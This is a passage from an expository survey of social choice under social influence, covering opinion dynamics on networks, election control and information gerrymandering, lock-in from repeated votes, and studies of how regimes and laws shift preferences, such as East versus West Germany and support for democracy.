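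Some theorists of deliberative democracy have argued that discussion can remove majority cycles even when it doesn't produce agreement. A profile is *single-peaked* if the alternatives can be arranged in a line, for example from left to right, so that everyone likes them less the further they are from her favourite on either side. Single-peaked profiles have no majority cycles. Brill and colleagues prove that in a hierarchy, the final profile is single-peaked if the rankings of the people at the top are, provided that nobody ever faces a tie among those she listens to. The result can fail when there are ties. Suppose two people at the top rank the alternatives A, B, C and C, B, A, and someone who listens to both ranks them A, C, B. She faces a tie on every pair, so she keeps her ranking. Each alternative now comes last for someone, which is impossible in a single-peaked profile of three alternatives.

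*Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* replaces pairwise comparisons with scores. Each person takes a weighted average of her contacts' Borda scores, ranks the alternatives by the result, and moves towards that ranking by at most one elementary change per round. Scores always give a consistent target ranking, possibly with ties, which avoids the problem of copying a cyclical majority. But the group may still never settle. Suppose four people form a ring and each listens only to the person before her. The first ranks A above B and B above C, the second ranks A and B equally above C, the third ranks all three equally, and the fourth ranks A above B and C, which are tied. Each person adopts her predecessor's ranking every round, so the rankings circulate forever.

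Stubborn people can have the same effect. Suppose Ed gives weight 0.8 to Fay and 0.2 to someone who always supports x, while Fay gives 0.8 to Ed and 0.2 to someone who always supports y. Ed starts with x and Fay with y. If both switch straight to the higher-scoring view at the same time, they swap views in every round. Moving in small steps doesn't prevent this, because the two then alternate between opposite views and indifference. Taking turns does prevent it, because if Ed moves first, he adopts y, and Fay has no reason to change. One way to prove that one-at-a-time updates converge in general would be to find a quantity that falls with every change, like Zehmakan's count of disagreements. For Borda scores, such a quantity is known only in special cases.

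### Influence as an aggregation rule

When discussion ends in agreement, it has already done the work of a voting rule. In DeGroot's model we can say exactly which rule. The final opinion is

Σ πⱼ × xⱼ(0), where πⱼ = Σ πᵢ × wᵢⱼ

The weights πⱼ add up to 1, and each person's weight depends on who listens to them and how much weight those listeners have. Ann's weight is ¼, and Ben's and Cara's are ⅜ each, so the group agrees on ¼ × 10 + ⅜ × 0 + ⅜ × 4 = 4.

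Ann has the least influence even though she is at the centre, because she gives 0.6 of her attention to the others and they give her only 0.4 in total. Everyone has equal influence exactly when each person receives as much attention from others as they give to others. Vojnović notes that in a network with one centre, the centre's influence doesn't depend on how many followers it has. If each follower gives the centre twice the share of attention that the centre gives to all its followers together, the centre has ⅔ of the total influence.

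This breaks anonymity before anyone votes. If Ann and Ben exchange their starting opinions, so that Ann is at 0, Ben at 10 and Cara still at 4, the group agrees on 5.25 instead of 4, and everyone prefers x instead of y. A majority vote at the end counts every ballot equally, but the winner still depends on who started with which opinion. If Ann listened to nobody and the others still listened to her, everyone would eventually adopt her view, and she would be a dictator under the combined procedure of discussion and voting.

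How much influence a person's position in the network gives them can depend on how preferences spread. Zehmakan also studies random copying, in which each person has a fixed probability each round of adopting the complete ranking of a randomly chosen contact. The group always ends up agreeing, and the chance that a ranking prevails is proportional to the total number of contacts its initial holders have.

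| Process | Ann's influence |
|---|---|
| DeGroot averaging | A weight of ¼ in the final opinion |
| Random copying | A ½ chance that everyone adopts her ranking |
| Majority dynamics, one person at a time | A ⅔ chance that everyone adopts x when only she prefers it |

Zehmakan calls random copying "fair" because of this proportionality. It gives every link equal weight, which is unfair to people with fewer links, since Ann's ranking is twice as likely to prevail as Ben's.

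In larger networks the inequality can be extreme. Suppose a network of 10,000 people contains 100 who all know each other, and each of them has 99 followers who know nobody else. If the 100 rank A first, everyone else eventually does too under majority swapping, whatever they wanted before. Zehmakan proves that in a network of n people, no group smaller than the square root of n can guarantee this. In well-mixed networks the group needs close to half the members. Real networks seem to lie in between. When Zehmakan gave one ranking to the 5% of users with the most contacts and the reverse ranking to everyone else, the well-connected users' ranking spread to over 20% of a Twitter network and almost half of the Facebook and Google Plus networks. Adding ten random contacts per user reduced the spread substantially.

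Unequal influence can be justified when people are estimating something, which is what DeGroot's model was meant for. A group estimating the cost of a project, for example, should listen more to its accountant. This defence is weaker for preferences, because there is no correct answer that well-connected people could be closer to. Another defence is that Ben chose to listen to Ann, but he didn't choose how much everyone else in the network listens to her.

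### Which rule a network of learners follows

In DeGroot's model, people's preferences differ only because their starting opinions differ. Vojnović studies agents that keep their own preferences while they influence each other. These agents could be language models that separate institutions train on data they can't share. Each agent has a fixed record of how often it prefers one alternative to another, and a position, which lists the probability that it would choose each alternative. Only the positions change, so the model describes how agents with fixed preferences adapt to each other and doesn't cover persuasion that changes those preferences.

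In each round, an agent takes the position that maximises

expected quality − β × divergence from a reference

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities departs from another. The number β, called the temperature, says how cautious the agent is. An alternative's quality is the probability that the agent prefers it to one drawn from a list of probabilities called the challenger. The best new position has a simple form:

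new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(quality of y / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Both the reference and the challenger can be either fixed or an average of the positions the agent observes, which makes four cases. Vojnović compares them on the network of Ann, Ben and Cara, with three alternatives. Ann values A at 6, B at 0 and C at 0.3, while Ben and Cara value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5. All have a temperature of 1.

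| Reference | Challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | The agents don't interact, and each favours its own best alternative |
| Fixed | Average | The agents influence each other but keep different positions |
| Average | Fixed | All agents settle on A |
| Average | Average | All agents settle on B |

An average reference makes the network act as a group. With a fixed challenger, quality can be any numerical score, and the agents all move to the alternative with the highest value of

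Σ (πᵥ / βᵥ) × rᵥ(y)

where rᵥ(y) is agent v's score for y and πᵥ is its influence as in DeGroot's model. A gets ¼ × 6 = 1.5 and B gets ¾ × 1 = 0.75, so A wins, and its odds against B roughly double in each round. This is a weighted version of the sum of utilities that Kulkarni and Neth recommend, and it has the same weakness about units. If Ann's score for A were 2 instead of 6, B would win. Each agent sets the scale of its own scores, so it can gain influence by inflating them.

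If the challenger is an average too, only the probabilities of preferring one alternative to another matter, and these can't exceed 1. Ann prefers A to B with probability 0.998, and the others prefer B to A with probability 0.73. Subtracting 0.5 (an even chance) from each probability and weighting by influence gives ¼ × 0.498 = 0.12 for A and ¾ × 0.23 = 0.17 for B. Ann's contribution can't exceed ¼ × 0.5 = 0.125, however strongly she feels.

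When the weighted comparisons form a cycle, no alternative can win in this way, so the result concerns a *maximal lottery* instead. This is a random choice that does at least as well as any other in a head-to-head comparison. For Condorcet's paradox with equal weights, it gives each alternative a one-third chance. Vojnović proves that the agents' combined position, averaged over all rounds, comes close to a maximal lottery, even if no agent holds that position in any round. It is less certain how close it comes. In the three-agent example with a temperature of 15, the proven bound on the long-run error is about 0.57, which guarantees nothing because every lottery is within 0.5. The agents disagreed much less in the simulation than the proof allows for, which would lower the bound to about 0.11.

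An agent's weight is πᵥ / βᵥ in both cases with an average reference, so equal attention is not enough for anonymity. Under equal attention, an agent with a quarter of another's temperature has four times the weight, because it moves further in each round and the others then include its new position in their averages.

These weights exist only if influence circulates. Suppose the reference is an average and the challenger is fixed, but Ann never updates and favours A over B by a factor of e⁶, about 403 to 1. Ben prefers B. He gives Ann a weight of 0.2 and starts each round mostly from his own last position, so his preference builds up to 1 / 0.2 = 5 times its size and lowers the exponent from 6 to 6 − 5 = 1. He ends up choosing A with probability 0.71 and B with probability 0.26, although he likes A less.

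Vojnović tested the case with an average reference and a fixed challenger on three copies of a small language model. Each copy learned to favour a different quality that human raters had scored, and each prompt had two possible responses. In the first run the central model had the least attention but the lowest temperature, and in the second it had the most attention and all temperatures were equal. After 25 rounds, the models' combined position favoured the predicted response on 94% of the prompts for which weighted and unweighted sums disagreed in the first run, and 93% in the second. The models only approximate the best position in each round, so the rule seems to hold despite some departure from the theory. The formula predicted speed less accurately, with a correlation between predicted and actual rates of change across prompts of 0.64 in one run and 0.77 in the other.

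## When voting results and social influence act on each other

When people influence each other before a vote, the winner can depend on who changes their mind first. Faliszewski, Koutecký and colleagues (2020), in *Opinion Diffusion and Campaigning on Society Graphs*, show this with a network of groups instead of individuals. All voters with the same ranking form one cluster, and two clusters are linked if their rankings differ by one swap of neighbouring alternatives. Their example has 146 voters and three alternatives:

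| Cluster | Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 21 |
| 2 | B, A, C | 10 |
| 3 | B, C, A | 10 |
| 4 | C, B, A | 21 |
| 5 | C, A, B | 42 |
| 6 | A, C, B | 42 |

The clusters form a ring, with cluster 6 linked to cluster 1. When a cluster's turn comes, its members look at their own cluster and the two linked to it. If one of the linked clusters has more than half of the three clusters' combined voters, the members adopt that cluster's ranking.

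At first, A and C have 63 first places each and B has 20. Suppose cluster 3 goes first. It sees 41 voters, 21 of them in cluster 4, so it joins cluster 4, which grows to 31. Cluster 4 then joins cluster 5 (42 of 73 voters), cluster 6 does the same (73 of 136), and cluster 2 joins cluster 1. Plurality now elects C by 115 votes to 31. If the clusters take turns in the order 2, 1, 5, 3, the moves are mirrored and A wins by 115 to 31. If all the clusters update at once, A and C tie at 73.

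This result doesn't depend on the initial tie. With nine more voters in cluster 1, A initially leads C by 72 first places to 63 and beats C head to head by 82 to 73. C still wins under the first order of updates, by 115 votes to 40.

In this model an empty cluster never fills again, so the process must stop. But Faliszewski and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some order of updates would let a given candidate win. They also point out that opinions may never settle if some people don't change their minds. Suppose A, B and C each have ten older supporters who never change, and four younger members start with A. Supporters of A listen to supporters of B, supporters of B to those of C, and supporters of C to those of A. The younger members therefore move on to the next alternative in every round. The alternative they currently favour has 14 votes and the others have 10 each,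 so the winner depends on when the election is held.

### Minorities that become majorities

A minority can also win by influencing the right people early. Suppose five people stand in a line and each listens to the people next to them. Persons 2 and 4 prefer x, and persons 1, 3 and 5 prefer y. Under majority dynamics, people adopt the view held by most of their contacts. If person 3 updates first, that person switches to x because both neighbours prefer it. Persons 2 and 4 then each face a tie and keep their view, persons 1 and 5 switch, and everyone prefers x. If person 2 updates first instead, that person switches to y, and y keeps its majority whatever happens next.

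Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues (2014) prove in *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks* that in almost every network, some initial minority can grow to at least half of the members and stay there. The exceptions are networks without any links and networks in which nearly everyone is linked to everyone else. A campaigner needs to arrange at most two changes of mind, after which the minority succeeds regardless of the order in which the others update their opinions.

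The minority in this result is very large, though, such as 49 people out of 100. Much smaller minorities can succeed in some networks, such as a star in which everyone listens only to the person at the centre. But deciding whether a given network has a successful minority of less than a quarter is NP-hard. The hard part is finding the right starting opinions. If a campaigner knows everyone's opinion, a computer can efficiently find the sequence of updates that wins her the most supporters.

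The theorem also concerns the worst case. Auletta and colleagues cite proofs that in well-mixed networks, if people start with random opinions, the initial majority almost always wins. Even these networks have some arrangement of opinions that lets a minority win, but it's unlikely to arise by chance.

### Steering an election through a network

In *Controlling Elections through Social Influence*, Wilder and Vorobeychik (2017) study a plurality election in which an attacker can show a message to a limited number of people. Each person who receives the message moves the attacker's candidate up one place in their ranking and may pass the message on to their contacts.

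The difficulty of the attacker's problem depends on her goal. If she wants to increase her candidate's expected margin, she can choose people one at a time, always adding whoever helps most. With two candidates, this gives at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement. The method works because returns diminish, as each new person is more likely than the last to reach only voters who have already had the message.

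If she wants to maximise her candidate's probability of winning, the returns from persuading more voters no longer diminish. Suppose her candidate needs ten more votes and nobody passes messages on. The first nine voters she persuades don't change the result, but the tenth does. Wilder and Vorobeychik prove that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best achievable probability is NP-hard, even with two candidates.

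Experiments tested both goals on four networks of 1,224 to 2,888 people or blogs, with random voter preferences. For the expected margin, the simple method achieved at least 73% of the result of a slower, exact method, and almost 100% with two candidates. For the probability of winning, it averaged only 40–60% of the exact method's result. In some close races, it found a plan with a 0.1% chance of success where the exact method found one with a 99% chance.

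The difficulty of close races is therefore weak protection, since an attacker with enough computing time can still find the better plan on networks of this size. However, the tests assume that the attacker knows the whole network, every voter's ranking and how likely people are to pass a message on, that she has no opponent, and that the message works on everyone who receives it. They measure how well she can choose her targets, not how persuasive real messages are. *Exploiting Social Influence to Control Elections Based on Scoring Rules* (2019) later studies the same problem for rules such as the Borda count, and *Multi-Winner Election Control via Social Influence* (2020) studies it for elections with several winners.

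Working with clusters makes large electorates easier to handle. Faliszewski and colleagues consider a campaigner who pays one unit to move her candidate up one place in one voter's ranking before the voters influence each other. The time to find the cheapest successful campaign grows quickly with the number of candidates but only logarithmically with the number of voters. In tests with up to 10,000 voters, the exact method was practical for up to four candidates. Two rougher methods often found campaigns that cost several times as much as the cheapest one.

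### Information gerrymandering

An electoral mapmaker can help a party by spreading its supporters across many districts that it wins narrowly and packing its opponents into a few. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) show that the way influence is distributed across a social network can give a party the same kind of advantage.

In their experiment, 24 players belonged to two parties of twelve, yellow and purple. For four minutes the players could change how they intended to vote, while each watched a running poll of six others. A player earned 2 if their own party ended with more than 60% of the votes, 0.5 if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. Players therefore wanted their party to win but preferred losing to deadlock.

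Every player appeared in exactly six polls, so the parties had equal total influence. But suppose 18 of the 24 polls show four yellow players and two purple ones, and the other six show only purple players. Each party appears 72 times, yet three quarters of the players see yellow ahead.

Stewart and colleagues measure this advantage by giving each player a score. If at least half of a player's poll comes from their own party, the score is that share; otherwise it is the negative of the other party's share. Suppose all twelve yellow players see a 4–2 yellow majority, while six of the twelve purple players see the same majority and the other six see only purple. Each yellow player scores 0.67. The first six purple players score −0.67 and the other six score 1, so purple's average is 0.17. The influence gap is the difference between the two parties' averages, which here is 0.5, the same as in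 the gerrymandered network in the experiment.

| Network | One party's average vote share (the favoured party, if any) | Games in which a party won |
|---|---|---|
| Every poll evenly split | 48% | 55% |
| Gerrymandered for one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side | 51% | 15% |
| Bots placed for both parties | 50% | 0% |

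Gerrymandering raised the favoured party's vote share and made it more likely to win than its opponent. Bots, which always voted for their own party, also raised its vote share, but the difference in wins was not statistically significant. A disadvantaged party can restore the balance by having its own members watch each other more, but if both parties do so, deadlock becomes much more common.

The study recruited 2,520 participants online, but some conditions had only about 20 games, and the 95% confidence interval for the favoured party's average share runs from 53% to 60%. No independent replication seems to have appeared. *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities* (2022) extends the idea to communities, echo chambers and more than two parties.

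The players' preferences also stayed fixed, because the payments determined them. A yellow player who switched to purple still wanted yellow to win, but expected deadlock if they didn't switch. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a network can change votes, but much weaker evidence that it can change what people want.

Stewart and colleagues also found significant differences between governing and other parties in six of eight European parliamentary chambers, using records of who sponsored bills together. Joint sponsorship is only an indirect sign of influence, since legislators may sponsor a bill together because they already agree.

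### When the result changes opinions

So far, influence has come before the vote, but the result of one vote can also affect the next. Suppose a group repeatedly chooses between x and y by majority, and a share m of its members supports x.

In the first case, people move towards the result. After each vote, one in ten of the winner's opponents come round to it:

- if x wins, the new m is m + 0.1 × (1 − m)
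- if y wins, the new m is 0.9 × m

In the second case, people move away from the result. One in ten of the winner's supporters turn against it, so the two formulas trade places. The table follows a group that starts with 52% support for x:

| Votes held so far | Support for x if people move towards the result | Support for x if people move away from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.568 | 0.468 |
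| 2 | 0.611 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.469 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.524 |
| Long run | Tends to 1 | Alternates between 0.474 and 0.526 |

When people move towards the result, x wins every time by a growing margin. If support had started at 48%, it would have fallen to 17% after ten votes. This effect, called lock-in, turns a four-point gap between two groups into a gap of about 67 points. The later landslides show only which side was slightly ahead in people's original preferences. The group would seem to prefer x strongly to someone who counted only the latest vote, but barely to someone who counted only the first.

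If y had won the first vote, the same people would have come to support y just as strongly, so the landslide can't show that x was the better choice.

Early accidents matter much more than late ones. If x loses three points to a scandal just before the first vote, y wins that vote and all the later ones. After ten votes, x would have to lose more than 33 points to the scandal for the winner to change. *Opinion dynamics under electoral shocks in competitive campaigns* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated campaigns, where early shocks could reverse an emerging majority and late ones had little or no effect.

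When people's preferences shift away from the winning option, the decision eventually flips at every vote. Each vote correctly measures what the majority wants at that moment, but after the group reacts, only about 47% still support the option it just chose. A close vote is also weak evidence of the group's initial preferences. If 90% support option x at first, x wins six times and then loses, and from then on the two options alternate just as they do in a group that began almost evenly divided.

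Whether the alternation is a problem depends on why people turn away from the current choice. Friends who tire of the food they had last week are happy to alternate. Citizens who find that each new tax rate goes too far would probably be better off with a rate in between, but they cannot vote for one when there are only two options.

Requiring 55% of the vote to replace the current decision slows the cycle but doesn't stop it. In the example, each decision then lasts for three votes instead of one, but people keep turning against it, and nearly 58% oppose it by the time the group replaces it. Slower reactions don't stop the cycle either. If only one person in a hundred turns away after each vote, support alternates between about 49.7% and 50.3%, and the decision still changes at every vote.

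### Mixed reactions

In most groups, some people probably move towards the result and others away from it. Let p be the share of members who conform, and suppose that one in ten of the people whose view doesn't fit their type changes after each vote. Conformists who opposed the winner start to support it, and contrarians who supported it stop. Then

- if x wins, the new m is 0.9 × m + 0.1 × p
- if y wins, the new m is 0.9 × m + 0.1 × (1 − p)

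If 60% of members conform and support for x starts at 52%, x wins every vote, but its support only approaches 60% because the other 40%, the contrarians, end up opposing whatever the group has chosen. This is still lock-in, because y would have won every vote if it had won the first. If only 40% conform, x wins twice and then x and y alternate as winners, with support for x between about 49.5% and 50.5%. Whether the group locks in or alternates therefore depends on whether conformists outnumber contrarians.

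Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, study voters who react to each other rather than to voting results. They assume that one of two alternatives is objectively correct. A few leaders never change their minds. Everyone else repeatedly meets a random person, who may be a leader, and adopts either that person's view or the opposite one.

Suppose three leaders support the correct alternative and two oppose it. If voters always imitate, each is right 60% of the time in the long run, however many voters there are. If they adopt the opposite view at one meeting in twenty, the average voter is right:

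- 58% of the time with 10 voters
- 53% of the time with 100 voters
- almost exactly 50% of the time with 10,000 voters

The number of leaders is fixed, so voters in a large electorate mostly meet each other, and even rare contrarian reactions erase what they learned from the leaders. Braha and de Aguiar prove that in the limit of a very large electorate, any lasting contrarian behaviour reduces the accuracy of both individuals and majorities to that of a coin toss.

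Imitation can make the majority less accurate. With these five leaders and pure imitation, the majority in a very large electorate is right only about 69% of the time. If each voter instead consulted one random leader and ignored other voters, the majority would almost certainly be right, because the voters' mistakes would be independent. In simulations, networks dominated by a few well-connected people made votes more alike and majorities less accurate, while networks of mostly local links did better. These results apply to disputes about facts but not to conflicts of preference.

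### Repeated votes in a network

Influence between people and influence from results can reinforce each other. When Ann, Ben and Cara averaged each other's opinions, a majority preferred x after one round of discussion and y at all other times. Now suppose they vote before each further round, and after each vote everyone's opinion moves a fifth of the way towards 10 if x wins or towards 0 if y wins.

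| First vote | Opinions at the first vote (Ann, Ben, Cara) | Opinions at the second vote | Later votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any discussion | 10, 0, 4 | 4.2, 1.6, 4.2 | y always wins |
| After one round | 5.2, 2, 5.2 | 5.4, 4.1, 6.2 | x always wins |

The result makes permanent a majority that would otherwise have lasted one round. If everyone moved only a tenth of the way after each vote, x would win the first vote and y would win every later one, because discussion would pull Ann back below 5 before the second vote. Someone who sets the date of the first vote can therefore decide the outcome of every later vote, but only if people respond strongly enough to results.

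The voting rule can matter too. In Mukherjee (2026), *Geometric Comparisons of Electoral Rules Under Feedback*, voters hold positions in a space of policies and move towards the winner after each election. But if everyone moves the same fraction η of the way and there are no random shocks, each election multiplies the variance of their positions by (1 − η)², whichever rule they use. With η = 0.1, ten elections remove about 88% of the variance, even if each winner is extreme.

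The voting rule still affects where voters end up. Mukherjee gives an example with voters at 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. If the winner always stands at the median, 0.85, everyone gradually moves there. If the winner always stands halfway between the two most distant voters, they all move to 0.5. Polarisation falls in both cases, so a fall can't show that the rule chose a fair compromise.

If voters respond differently, the rule can also affect how fast they converge. Mukherjee assumes that voters further from the winner move a larger fraction of the way, and proves an upper limit on the disagreement that remains after each election. The limit is lower when the furthest voter is closer to the winner, so it is lower if 0.5 wins than if 0.85 wins. But a lower limit doesn't guarantee less disagreement. Suppose the fraction each voter moves is 0.1 plus a tenth of her distance from the winner. The variance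 starts at 0.157. After one election, it falls to 0.106 if 0.85 wins, but only to 0.114 if 0.5 wins. This is because the voter at 0 is the main source of disagreement, and she moves further when the winner is further away.

Mukherjee states that the limits don't rank the actual outcomes, and uses more than 1,000 simulated runs to compare them. In these runs, winner-take-all rules reduced disagreement among voters less than a benchmark that combined the candidates' positions did, but they kept candidates closer to their own supporters.

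Another simulation, *Effect of Electoral Seat Bias on Political Polarization* (2026), combines both kinds of feedback. Most voters near a party move closer to it, while distant voters are about as likely to move away from it as towards it. Voters who disapprove of the governing party's record also move towards the competitor they ranked second. A party that wins can therefore draw its core supporters closer while losing other supporters.

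Polls create similar feedback before an election. In *Negative partisanship drives anti-frontrunner volatility in election dynamics* (2026), undecided voters who dislike one candidate tell pollsters they support the other, so a candidate can gain support because the rival has some.

Polls can make votes cycle even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose four voters support A, three prefer B to C to A, and three prefer C to B to A. A poll shows A ahead with four votes, against three each for B and C. Each supporter of B sees that one more vote would bring C level with A, and each supporter of C sees the same for B. If all six switch at once, B and C still have three votes each, A still leads, and the next poll gives all six the same reason to switch back.

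*Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) studies voters who all respond to the same poll in this way. A clear first poll mostly helps them coordinate, while repeated polls in close three-way races may keep them oscillating. Several of these cycles depend on everyone reacting at the same time. The study leaves open whether they would persist if voters reacted one after another, and whether they occur in real elections.

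## Evidence that decisions change preferences

To solve a social choice MDP, a planner needs a full transition model for each type of member. Knowing whether members move towards the group's decisions or away from them is not enough. No study seems to have estimated such a model for a real organisation, so most of the evidence comes from whole populations that lived through a change of regime or law.

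### What a changed answer can mean

Suppose 40% of people say they support a policy before the government adopts it, and 50% say so a year later. Some of the new supporters may have learned that the policy costs less than they feared. Others may have lost their jobs and now stand to gain from it. Some may have supported it all along and only now feel free to say so.

The survey may also have reached different people. Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 residents are old and 80% of them support a policy, compared with 50% of everyone else. Total support is 56%. If 200 young people replace the old ones, and 40% of the newcomers support the policy, total support falls to 48% even though nobody has changed their mind.

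Different data help with each problem:

| Other explanation | Data that help to exclude it |
|---|---|
| New information | Questions about beliefs as well as preferences |
| Changed circumstances | Records of income, work and benefits |
| A different sample | A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly |
| Greater willingness to say something | Secret votes or indirect measures of attitudes |
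| A trend that was already under way | Places that adopted the policy later or not at all |

Researchers like staggered reforms, which reach different places at different times, for the reason given in the last row. If support rises from 40% to 50% where the policy takes effect and from 42% to 48% where it doesn't, the estimated effect is 10 − 6 = 4 points. This estimate is right only if support would have risen by the same number of points in both places without the policy.

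When preferences seem to change after a decision, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that people learned something. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik 2026) describes a formal difference between learning and a change in taste. If Ann's tastes are fixed and she is only finding out what they are, her current estimate of how much she will like something is also her best forecast of her later estimate. Suppose she thinks a policy is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to her. Her estimate is 5 before she tries the policy and will be either 10 or 0 afterward. Over many such trials, the average should stay at 5. If people in her position regularly end up at 8, either they were too pessimistic or the policy changed their tastes. Pramanik also argues that when past choices affect preferences, they can produce patterns of choice that no model without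 such feedback can reproduce. These arguments are theoretical and are not tested on data, and a country that changes its regime once provides only one trial.

Even a planner who records only rankings needs to know why they change. People can learn a given fact only once, so a transition probability measured while they are learning it will be too high afterwards.

### East and West Germany

From 1945 to 1990 Germans lived under two opposed systems. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) studied whether living under communism had made people want more or less from the state. They used data from a German household panel whose members were asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for five groups, including the unemployed, the sick and the old. Their sample had about 11,400 answers from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans, counting each person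 once per survey year.

In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points (depending on the question) more likely than similar West Germans to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state". By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. People had therefore moved towards the system they lived under, even though one might have expected many of them to turn against an intrusive state.

The panel allowed several checks:

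- **Circumstances:** The East was poorer and received large transfers from the West. Adjusting for regional transfers reduced the East-West difference by about a quarter on average.
- **Sample:** About two thirds of the narrowing remained among people who answered in both years. The rest came from younger people replacing older ones.
- **Willingness to answer:** In the 1998 election, the successor to East Germany's ruling party won about 20% of the vote in the East and 1–2% in the West. Its eastern share fell in 2002, as the survey gap did.
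- **Beliefs:** East Germans were 11 points more likely to say that social conditions determine what they can achieve. Adjusting for this belief made the gap only slightly smaller, though they may have differed in other beliefs too.

The gap also grew with age. It was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute this to the longer time older people had spent under communism.

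All this assumes that the East and West German populations were alike before Germany was divided, but *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that they weren't. The border followed older state and provincial boundaries. In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 40.6% of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany and 25.4% in those that became West Germany. About a fifth of the East's population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left probably differed in their politics from those who stayed.

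Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln anticipated the point about migration. They argue that if the gap came only from who had moved, it would not have narrowed among the same individuals. This is a good argument, and it makes the narrowing better evidence than the gap. The age pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because older East Germans also grew up closer in time to the pre-war differences. Even the narrowing might partly reflect the end of a hard transition, since the first survey took place seven years after reunification.

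The 7% of East Germans who had moved to the West after reunification differed from West Germans in their views at most half as much as those who stayed. Living among West Germans may have changed their views, or people who wanted less from the state may have been more willing to move.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated from the change between 1997 and 2002 that the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept shrinking at the same speed. It did not keep shrinking at that speed. When the panel survey repeated the question in 2017, the gap on support for the sick, for example, had hardly changed since 2002. A simple Markov model would not have predicted this. If East and West Germans react to their shared system with the same fixed probabilities, the gap should shrink by the same factor every five years. It shrank to 63% of its size between 1997 and 2002, so by 2017 it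 should have been 0.63³, or about a quarter, of its 2002 size.

| Year | Actual gap (percentage points) | Gap in the Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| 2002 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 2017 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

Among people who answered in all three years, the East-West gap did not narrow significantly after 2002. On two of the five questions, even people born after reunification were significantly more likely to favour the state if they had a parent from the East. West Germans, the comparison group, also wanted more from the state in 2017 than in 1997.

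Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Laudenbach, Malmendier and Niessen-Ruenzi studied how communism affected East Germans' investments. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Communism still matters liberty still matters* (2020), the effects reverse for people who had bad experiences of the regime, such as pollution, religious oppression or a lack of Western television.

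### Experience of democracy

With data from only one country, researchers can't separate the effects of its political system from everything else that happened there. In *On the endogeneity of political preferences*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015) therefore used 380,000 observations from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013 to compare people in the same country and year who had spent different lengths of time under democracy. About 8.5 more years under democracy was associated with as much extra support for it as having secondary rather than only primary education.

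*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2022) compares age groups within countries, using surveys of about 540,000 people in 113 countries. It estimates that 20 more years of democracy raise support for it by about 8% of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile if answers follow a bell curve.

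Almost all of the increase in support for democracy came from living under democracies that had delivered economic growth, political stability and public services. Living under an unsuccessful democracy didn't raise support. A planner's transition model would therefore need to include both the group's decision and how well it turned out.

Acemoglu and colleagues checked whether their results only reflected a general change in society. A country's democratic record before someone's birth had no effect on that person's support for democracy, and living under democracy didn't affect attitudes to family or neighbours. They found similar effects when they used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict when a country would become democratic, which makes it less likely that support for democracy caused democratisation. Among immigrants, experience of democracy was also associated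 with stronger support for it.

It is harder to tell whether people had acquired a taste for democracy or learned that it works. The importance of success suggests that they learned. But Acemoglu and colleagues found that each extra year of democracy had about the same effect throughout life, whereas someone who is only learning should usually learn less from each further year.

The two studies may disagree about undemocratic regimes. According to *Love for democracy takes time*, Goethe University Frankfurt's press release on the 2015 work, people also get used to dictatorships. Acemoglu and colleagues found no similar effect for undemocratic governments, whether successful or not.

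Christopher Claassen's *In the Mood for Democracy?* (2020), by contrast, reports that national support for democracy tends to fall when a country becomes more democratic and rise when it becomes less so. Both findings could be true, because a comparison of people within the same country and year leaves out any reaction they all share, and national averages can hide a slow effect that depends on how long each person has lived under a system.

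Claassen was testing the thermostatic model, which Christopher Wlezien set out in 1995 in *The Public as Thermostat*. It treats an answer to "should the government spend more or less?" as the difference between the spending a person wants and the spending there is:

demand for more spending = preferred level − actual level

If someone wants the government to spend 55 and it raises spending from 40 to 50, her demand for more falls from 15 to 5, even though she still wants 55. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on government spending. A planner who treated "more" and "less" as the alternatives would think each increase had turned people against spending. The planner could avoid this mistake by asking people what level they want, or by including the current level in the state.

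### Laws, courts and parties

US states legalised same-sex marriage in different years, which allows comparisons between them. Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019) studied anti-gay bias among about a million visitors to a website that tests attitudes. Bias was already falling before legalisation, and it fell faster afterwards in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves. In states that had not, bias rose after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015.

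The same right seems to have had opposite effects depending on who introduced it. But the states that acted first already differed from the others, so differences between their residents may explain the result. The visitors were also volunteers, and different people took part each year.

Tankard and Paluck (2017) separated what people thought of same-sex marriage from what they thought other Americans thought. The 2015 ruling made people see more public support for it, but didn't change their own attitudes. Other surveys may therefore overstate changes in attitudes, because people who believe that opinion has shifted may hide an unpopular view. Ofosu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also using a test based on reaction times, which is harder to fake, but such a test may not measure preferences.

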